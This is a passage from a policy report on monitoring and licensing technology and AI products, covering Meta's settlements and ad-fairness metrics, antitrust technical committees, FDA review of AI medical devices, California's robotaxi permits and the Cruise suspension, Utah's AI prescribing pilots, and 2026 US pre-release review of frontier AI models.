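About $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. Roughly $5 billion more is due only if Meta's competitors accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix list those competitors as TikTok, YouTube and Snap. Meta's account, reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists only TikTok and YouTube, with half the conditional money tied to each. It gives the required measures as a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks. If the condition is met, Meta's own limits also become stricter.

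This is an unusual answer to the problem that an order binds only one company. Meta pays more if its rivals are bound, presumably because losing teenagers to TikTok would cost it more than the payment, and the states have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to pursue the others. On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter calling on TikTok and YouTube to join. The condition also adds something to verify, because somebody has to decide whether another company's duties are equivalent to Meta's. If YouTube accepted a one-hour limit but exempted most of its longer videos, Meta and the states could easily disagree about whether that was equivalent.

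### A target for an algorithm

The housing case began in 2018 with a complaint by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The government alleged that Facebook's advertising system discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits, partly through the algorithms that chose which users saw housing ads. An advertiser could target everyone in a city and still reach mostly white users. The Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

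The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, software that adjusts who sees a housing advertisement. When the parties signed, they hadn't agreed how well it had to work. They gave themselves until December 2022 to choose targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the government could go back to court. They agreed on targets in early January 2023, which extended the decree to June 27, 2026. It was sensible to wait until engineers had built and tested something before setting the targets, and the deadline meant that Meta couldn't stall without risking a return to court.

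Variance here means the difference in sex or racial makeup between the people who could have seen an advertisement and the people who did. The people who could have seen it, called the eligible audience, are those who fit the advertiser's choices and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by how many they saw. If women make up 55% of that weighted audience for an apartment listing but receive 47% of the listing's impressions (the times it appeared on a screen), 8% of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the audience, so the variance for sex is 8%. For race, variance is the total share of impressions that would have to move among several groups.

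The targets concern the share of advertisements that stay under a given variance. Take ten listings with variances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 13%. Nine of them are at or below 10%, and five are at or below 5%, so the scores are 90% and 50%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) sets the real targets beside Meta's results for May to August 2024. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions they were:

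| Trait | Variance at or below | Target share of ads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The ten imaginary listings would miss both targets for sex. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets, it said Meta had to reach the 10% ones by the end of 2023. Smaller advertisements, with at least 300 impressions, had slightly lower targets. About one large advertisement in twelve could exceed 10% variance for sex by any amount, so one shown only to men would count the same as one at 11%.

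### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed the reviewer and the government had a veto, with the judge choosing if they couldn't agree. The two sides chose Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and Meta paid its reasonable fees. The reviewer needed expertise in algorithmic fairness, could not have worked for either side on the matter, and had to disclose any other work for them in the previous five years. The reviewer could ask for whatever it needed to verify the targets, and a judge would settle any dispute that talks didn't resolve.

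If Meta missed its targets, it had to explain why and say how it would fix the problem. The government could start the formal dispute process only after Meta had missed them for two four-month periods in a row, and that process allowed at least 60 days for talks before anyone went to the judge. Meta could therefore have missed the targets for about ten months before a court heard about it.

Guidehouse calculated the same scores as Meta, to a tenth of a percentage point, and verified compliance. It had also verified compliance for the first four months of 2023. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations started from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created artificial users and advertisements and ran Meta's method on them.

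That test revealed several weaknesses. Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and neighborhoods, and the scores changed with how confident an estimate had to be before Meta counted it. Random noise that Meta added to protect privacy could make the scores look better when an advertisement had few impressions. Guidehouse considered the noise and the confidence cutoff reasonable. It also found that some samples were too small and that some impressions were left out of the count, but even the largest error these problems could have caused was smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

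The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last revised the page in January 2025, 17 months before the decree ended, so the public cannot tell from it whether Meta kept meeting its targets to the end. Guidehouse owed its reports to the government and Meta, so the government decided whether to publish them.

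Meeting the targets didn't prove that more people saw housing advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The decree counted impressions instead of people, so showing one woman a listing ten times scored the same as showing it to ten women. It also let Meta reduce variance by showing listings less to men instead of more to women. If a listing gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women in an evenly split audience, Meta can bring the variance to zero by cutting the men's impressions to 400.

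A different clause worked more like a license. Before Meta added a new option for targeting housing advertisements, it had to give the government 30 days to object, and if the two couldn't agree, Meta needed the court's approval. Someone at the Justice Department had to judge, without a score, whether an option such as an interest in a particular kind of music was a stand-in for race.

### Which safeguards fit a number?

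A numerical standard works best when a safeguard faces the same situation many times and everyone agrees what counts as a failure. For example, a monitor could send Finch's chatbot 1,000 scripted messages about self-harm and count how often it shows a crisis line. The monitor should write new messages each quarter and keep them secret so that Finch can't train the chatbot on them.

Even when a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a monitor can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 clean tests, Finch's rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If its users send two million such messages a year, it could fail up to 6,000 times a year. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, the monitor would need about three million clean tests, which is feasible for a crisis line but not for anything that takes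 a team of experts a week to try.

A pass rate is also misleading when someone is looking for the failures. Even if a filter blocks 99.9% of requests for help with a weapon, a criminal can keep rewording a request until one gets through and then share the wording. The monitor learns more by giving skilled testers a fixed amount of time and recording how long they take to break the filter, though the result depends heavily on who the testers are.

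An outside monitor can check some safeguards with a simple yes or no, such as the written approvals and 48-hour incident reports that a court could require from OpenAI. It's much harder to check whether the employee who signed an approval thought carefully first. Facebook's duty to review the privacy risks of each new product has the same weakness, since an assessor can count completed reviews far more easily than it can find a risk they all missed.

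Compliance is hardest to assess when a term requires good judgment about cases nobody has listed, such as keeping inappropriate posts from teenagers or making a model's behavior match human values. An order can still include such terms, but it must then specify whose judgment counts. Two antitrust decrees assigned part of the judging to committees of engineers.

### Microsoft's technical committee

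After American courts found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved a settlement in November 2002 between the company, the federal government and several states. Among other things, Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers, so that rival servers could work with Windows too. Judging whether a rival could build a working product from Microsoft's instructions required programming expertise.

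The decree created a committee of three software experts. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had offices on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, and Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff. The experts could read the source code for Windows, interview employees and take complaints from competitors. They reported to the government every six months.

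The committee had no power to order anything. Its members could not testify, and nobody could use its findings as evidence in court. A government lawyer who learned of a breach from the committee would have had to prove it from other sources in a contempt hearing. Keeping the committee's work out of court probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to it.

The committee helped expose the decree's largest failure when its engineers tried to write working software from Microsoft's protocol documents and found them full of gaps and errors. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documents, and the parties extended the protocol terms by two years. Hundreds of Microsoft staff worked on the new version. The committee tracked the errors it found, but an error count is a poor measure of progress because it rises when testers look harder. Kollar-Kotelly later extended the rest of the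 decree to match, and the parties agreed to a further extension in 2009. The decree was meant to last five years but ended in May 2011, after eight and a half.

So the committee could detect noncompliance that a lawyer reading the documents would have missed, but getting the problems fixed took most of a decade. Compliance also did little to reduce Microsoft's dominance of personal computers, most of which still ran Windows in 2011, but that was a weakness of the remedy that monitoring could not have fixed.

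### Google's technical committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. A year later he barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but he declined to make it sell Chrome. The final judgment, from December 2025, lasts six years and sets up a technical committee to help the government enforce it.

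Mehta wanted members with a mix of expertise in software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioral science, and data privacy and security. They may see Google's source code and algorithms if they agree to keep them confidential. Nobody who has worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months can serve, and members must wait a year after leaving the committee before working for any of these companies. Six months is short, but most people who understand a modern search engine learned about it at one of those companies. A committee on frontier models would have even fewer experts to choose from.

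One of the committee's main jobs is advising on how to protect users' privacy when Google hands over their search and click data. Engineers can add random noise to the data, as Meta did with its race estimates, and state exactly how much they added. Too little noise might let a competitor work out who made a search, while too much would make the data useless to the competitors the order was meant to help. The committee can measure both effects, but it still has to recommend how much privacy to give up for how much competition, and Google would benefit from the answer that makes the data least useful. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to postpone the data-sharing terms during the appeal.

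## How does approval before release work for AI products that already need it?

The monitors at Meta and Microsoft checked products already in use, but some AI products in the United States need a regulator's permission before release. These include software that reads medical scans, self-driving cars and, in Utah, a system that prescribes acne treatment. Regulators have sometimes acted within weeks when a product went wrong. They have been worse at spotting problems in advance, partly because their rules often require less evidence than most people would expect.

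### The FDA's three routes

A company needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most AI software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. It applies by one of three routes, depending mainly on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on sale:

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
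- **De Novo** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, and the FDA sets conditions that later devices of the same kind must also meet.
- **PMA** is for the riskiest devices, such as those that keep a patient alive. It demands the most evidence, usually including clinical trials.

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo route. The software checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at 10 clinics, where it detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for about 90% of the others. Two years later the FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route, based on a comparison with IDx-DR.

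Nearly every AI device takes the 510(k) route. According to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list (96%) had come through it. By September 4, 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found none that used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's long record therefore comes from software with one narrow job, so it's a limited guide to how the agency would handle a chatbot.

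### What the FDA asks to see

A 510(k) application doesn't have to include a trial on patients. A company can often test its software on stored scans and show that it performs about as well as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so there can be a long chain of equivalent products without anyone running a trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) criticizes the route for this reason. Software that finds more tumors is more accurate, but patients benefit only if finding those tumors leads to treatment that helps them.

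Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical study, and only four of those studies came with details of their design. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices to compare recall rates:

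| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Public documents don't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but much of that gap may have other causes. Software sold as part of a physical machine had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software sold alone. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, a typical device with no reported safety problems had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlapped almost entirely.

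*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found recalls for 60. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for factors such as specialty and type of manufacturer. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that the review misses faults that show up quickly in ordinary use.

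Neither study can prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may be more careful in other ways too. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because the FDA's term covers software corrections as well as withdrawals, and a fault that nobody looks for never leads to a recall. A bigger gap is that the FDA's list shows only the devices it authorized, so nobody can tell from it how many bad products the agency turned away or how many companies fixed a fault because a reviewer asked about it.

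The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices was how people used the software, which affected 12 of the 43. Testing the software alone would not have found those problems, and the FDA relies on reports after sale to catch them. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and they start nearly all recalls themselves. The agency can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. Fixing recalled devices can be slow. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

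### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for software that a company may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to get future changes approved together with the device. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without applying again.

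Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan could say that it will retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner and release an update only if the updated software still finds at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a set of images never used for training. An update that also looked for pneumonia would need a new application.

Approving a plan for future changes in advance is a good answer to a problem with court orders and FTC settlements, which tend to freeze safeguards as they were when the parties signed. It works for software that reads X-rays because the software's job stays the same from one version to the next. The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do only by testing it after training, so it can't list the changes beforehand. It could still commit in advance to tests, and agree to go back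 to the regulator if the model failed one or showed an ability that the plan didn't cover.

### Driverless cars in California

Two California agencies license driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car can safely use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows |
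|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Road tests with a person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Road tests with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Public use, within approved places and conditions |
| Pilot | CPUC | Passenger rides without fares |
| Deployment | CPUC | Paid rides |

A company applying to the DMV for a deployment permit must define the places and conditions in which its cars are designed to drive. The DMV issues the permit if it's satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk of death or injury. The company then sends the CPUC a passenger safety plan, which explains things such as how riders will recognize their car, how they can reach a person for help and what happens if someone hostile approaches. Since April 28, 2026, the state has also required 50,000 test miles per phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according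 to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the way the company runs it are safe.

A company that wants to expand needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC. In November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo, Google's sister company, to operate in more of the state and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The CPUC's staff then asked Waymo how it would keep children from riding alone and protect passengers during a major disruption, and approved the expansion on August 14, 2026, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

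### What the regulators knew about Cruise

In December 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, asked to expand its paid driverless service from part of San Francisco at night to the whole city at all hours. City agencies objected. Between May 29 and the end of 2022, people had called 911 about 92 driverless cars that stopped where they shouldn't have, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses, run over a fire hose and driven into emergency scenes. The city wanted Cruise kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and wanted its fleet to grow in set steps.

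On August 10, 2023, the CPUC approved the expansion by three votes to one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023) and set no limit on fleet size. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) calls the incidents concerning but dismisses the city's reports as "anecdotes". Cruise had reported five collisions under its permit, none with injuries. The commission's rules set no minimum level of performance, and the DMV was responsible for driving safety.

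The commission also rejected the city's estimate that Cruise cars had far more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The city had based it on about 790,000 miles, which the commission thought too few to compare with a national average. That was a fair statistical objection, but the mileage was also too low to show that Cruise was safe. Thin evidence should count against an applicant for a license, but the commission's rules mostly required Cruise to submit a complete and reasonable plan, so it counted against the city instead.

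### The crash of October 2, 2023

Less than eight weeks later, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. Cruise could request a hearing, but that would not pause the suspension.

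The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) sets no end date for the suspension and lists misrepresentation as one of four grounds. The agency didn't have to prove that Cruise meant to deceive, or that its cars were generally more dangerous than human drivers. It suspended the driverless testing permit along with the deployment permit because test cars might react the same way, although the crash involved a car in public service. Cruise could still test with a driver in the car. Under the CPUC's rules, losing the DMV permit also automatically ended Cruise's paid driverless rides.

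The fines were small by comparison. The CPUC charged Cruise its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld the full story, according to NBC Bay Area. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal road safety regulator a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of reporting to prosecutors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. General Motors, which had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

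The licensing system failed to prevent the crash, and stricter rules might have failed too, since few people would have thought to test what a car does with a person trapped beneath it. The regulator took Cruise's cars off the road 22 days after the crash. The delay came mostly from Cruise withholding information, which shows how much a regulator depends on the company for facts. A license at least lets the regulator penalize this by suspending the company, without waiting to find out how dangerous the product is.

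### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco sued the CPUC on December 11, 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues California commission for allowing self-driving vehicle expansion* (2024). Because Cruise was no longer operating, the case narrowed to Waymo's permit. A state appeals court ruled for the commission on January 14, 2025.

Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the court would reverse the commission only if no reasonable person could have reached its conclusions. The city argued that the commission had considered passengers' safety but neglected everyone else's. The judges thought it was reasonable to leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it, and noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision in which the commission divided the work that way. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's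 Safety Nod* (2025) reports that they accepted that Waymo had a good safety record and rejected the city's crash figures because the data were too limited.

Anyone who thinks a license is too lenient therefore has to object while the agency is writing the rules, often years before the product is released. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee protested against Waymo's expansion in 2026. The CPUC's staff likewise refused to consider their arguments about jobs, blocked trolley tracks and local control, because a protest can't reopen policy that the commission has already settled.

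The city eventually got much of what it wanted. The April 2026 rules require companies to report cars that get stuck, answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and clear an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. Police can also write up a driverless car for a traffic violation. But the city had asked for better reporting and limits on growth more than three years earlier, in early 2023.

### Keeping Waymo off the freeway

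The new rules also let the DMV restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive, or how many it can run, without suspending the whole permit. The DMV can now impose a limit like the one Cruise agreed to in 2023, when the DMV asked it to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones even after Waymo had taken corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports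 that the restriction covers both deployment and driverless testing, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problem. Waymo could keep running on city streets. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, its second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo emphasized that the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. That favors the DMV's approach, because a private plaintiff would have had no injury to sue over and would have struggled to show that irreparable harm was likely. However, the DMV didn't tell the public about its order until six days after it took effect.

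### Utah's acne prescriptions

In Utah, only licensed professionals can prescribe medicine, but a state office can suspend parts of such rules for a company that wants to try something new with AI. In October 2026 it did this for Nolla Health, whose AI can now write a patient's first acne prescription without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

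*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 through 500, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample.

These counts give only modest assurance. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, 100 patients without a serious mistake would still be consistent with a true error rate as high as 3%, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, most of which do little worse than irritate the skin (though doctors avoid some in pregnancy), but not for blood thinners. Reaching a patient count also means little unless somebody has decided how many errors would stop the rollout.

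The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and to get written approval from all parties before changing it. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes, so an injured patient can still sue. The state also says that it isn't endorsing the product. The agreement is close to the mix of regulation and liability that Shavell recommends based on his model.

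An earlier pilot shows that such a deal can leave out the state's medical board. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that about 10% are reviewed at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. On April 20 the board urged the office to suspend the program, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it, and that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if no doctor reassessed them. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass difficult cases to a physician and that patients can always ask for one. The department is right that the pilot will produce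 evidence, but the board's members were best placed to suggest which cases count as difficult.

### Does licensing protect large firms?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. A large company can spread the cost of an application over many sales and afford staff who know the regulator. People who oppose licensing AI often make this argument. The doctors' objections in Utah could partly reflect a wish to limit competition, since the AI does work that patients now pay doctors for.

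California's figures seem to support the claim that approval before release favors large, established companies, but the permit process probably explains little of the pattern. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, six have received permits to test without one, and only Waymo has a deployment permit. A startup with five cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would complete the 50,000 test miles for one phase in 100 days. Building a car that can drive itself costs far more, as General Motors found with Cruise, and GM's size did not keep Cruise from losing its permit. The taxi trade was the established business with the most to lose, and the regulator rejected an attempt by San Diego's taxi committee to use the process to keep Waymo out.

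Medical devices also give a mixed picture. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied, and private companies, which are often smaller, made nearly half. The FDA charges small businesses a quarter of the usual fee for most applications. In fiscal year 2025, the reduced fee was about $6,000 for a 510(k) and $135,000 for a PMA. The predicate system also helps later entrants. For example, EyeArt could rely on the category that IDx-DR had opened. Nolla got its approval after raising only $4.5 million, according to Simplify's *Nolla Health*.

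The charge is more convincing where a regulator bargains with one company at a time. Utah's waiver lets Nolla do something that an identical competitor can't do until it negotiates its own agreement. The charge would also become more convincing if the FDA demanded better evidence, because a trial like the one for IDx-DR would cost a startup a much larger share of its money than it would cost a large manufacturer, making it harder for small companies to compete. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. A startup could then sell its device while it paid for the study, but its first patients would be using a product that nobody had properly tested.

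## Do governments already license general-purpose AI models?

China licenses general-purpose AI services offered to its public. The European Union does not license models, although the European Commission can demand that a company withdraw one after release. The United States has no licensing law for general-purpose models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take down two of them, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a launch at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right call the result de facto licensing, a system that is officially voluntary but in practice lets the government decide whether a release goes ahead.

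### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

American officials were already testing models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then Anthropic had announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House was preparing an executive order.

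President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. Officials had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory license. According to the R Street Institute, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down.

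Most of the dates below come from Protect Democracy's complaint in a public-records lawsuit and from Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for foreign access, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
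| June 26 | The department clears Mythos 5 for listed organizations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| July 8 | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August 3–4 | Officials finish the voluntary framework and show it to selected companies |
| October 30 | The government refuses to release any of its records on the framework |

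Fable 5 was the public version of the model, with filters against dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 was a less restricted version for selected organizations. The June 12 letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before it exported either model or let any foreign person use it, according to the text in News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

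This was legally a license requirement, imposed on one company ten days after Trump's order disclaimed licensing for the whole industry. It lasted 18 days, and Anthropic in effect negotiated its conditions while its product was off the market. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. In his letter, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the controls ended four days later, after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments.

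According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed without being ordered to, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The broad launch waited at least 12 days. The government had shut down OpenAI's closest rival two weeks earlier, so it's hard to know how freely OpenAI chose.

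At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

### A framework that the public can't read

In August the White House showed the finished framework to a group of technology companies and declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main terms from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials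 encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to sell, which is sensible because testing an early version reveals little about the finished product.

Companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller developers did not know whether it would apply to them. Semafor reported industry concern that unbriefed firms wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

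The framework leaves out open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, noted that these models were then less capable than the best American ones. That is a reason to worry about them less today, but review before release matters more for open-weight models than for any other kind because nobody can recall them afterward. Officials were considering whether to extend the framework to them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

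The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. On October 30 the government answered that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government claimed an exemption for classified information, among others, to withhold that document, although a White House official had implied to reporters in August that the framework was unclassified.

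As of early November 2026, the framework remained voluntary and secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer in the program may share its model with foreign governments.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The June 12 letter rested on export-control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau can send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public rulemaking, and the bureau has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that, unlike license applications, the letters don't need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments. Banning the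 two models therefore took less consultation than licensing them would have.

A second rule explains why the letter could cover people inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule makes sense for blueprints, because an engineer who has studied them can carry the knowledge home.

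The rule is much harder to apply to a hosted model. A user types a question, Anthropic's computers work out a reply and the user reads it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as releasing the technology:

- The bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.
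- It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

The last point also applies to the government's best argument, which concerns distillation. In distillation, a rival copies some of a model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them, so the government could argue that access gives the technology away. But if the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should do so for a chatbot.

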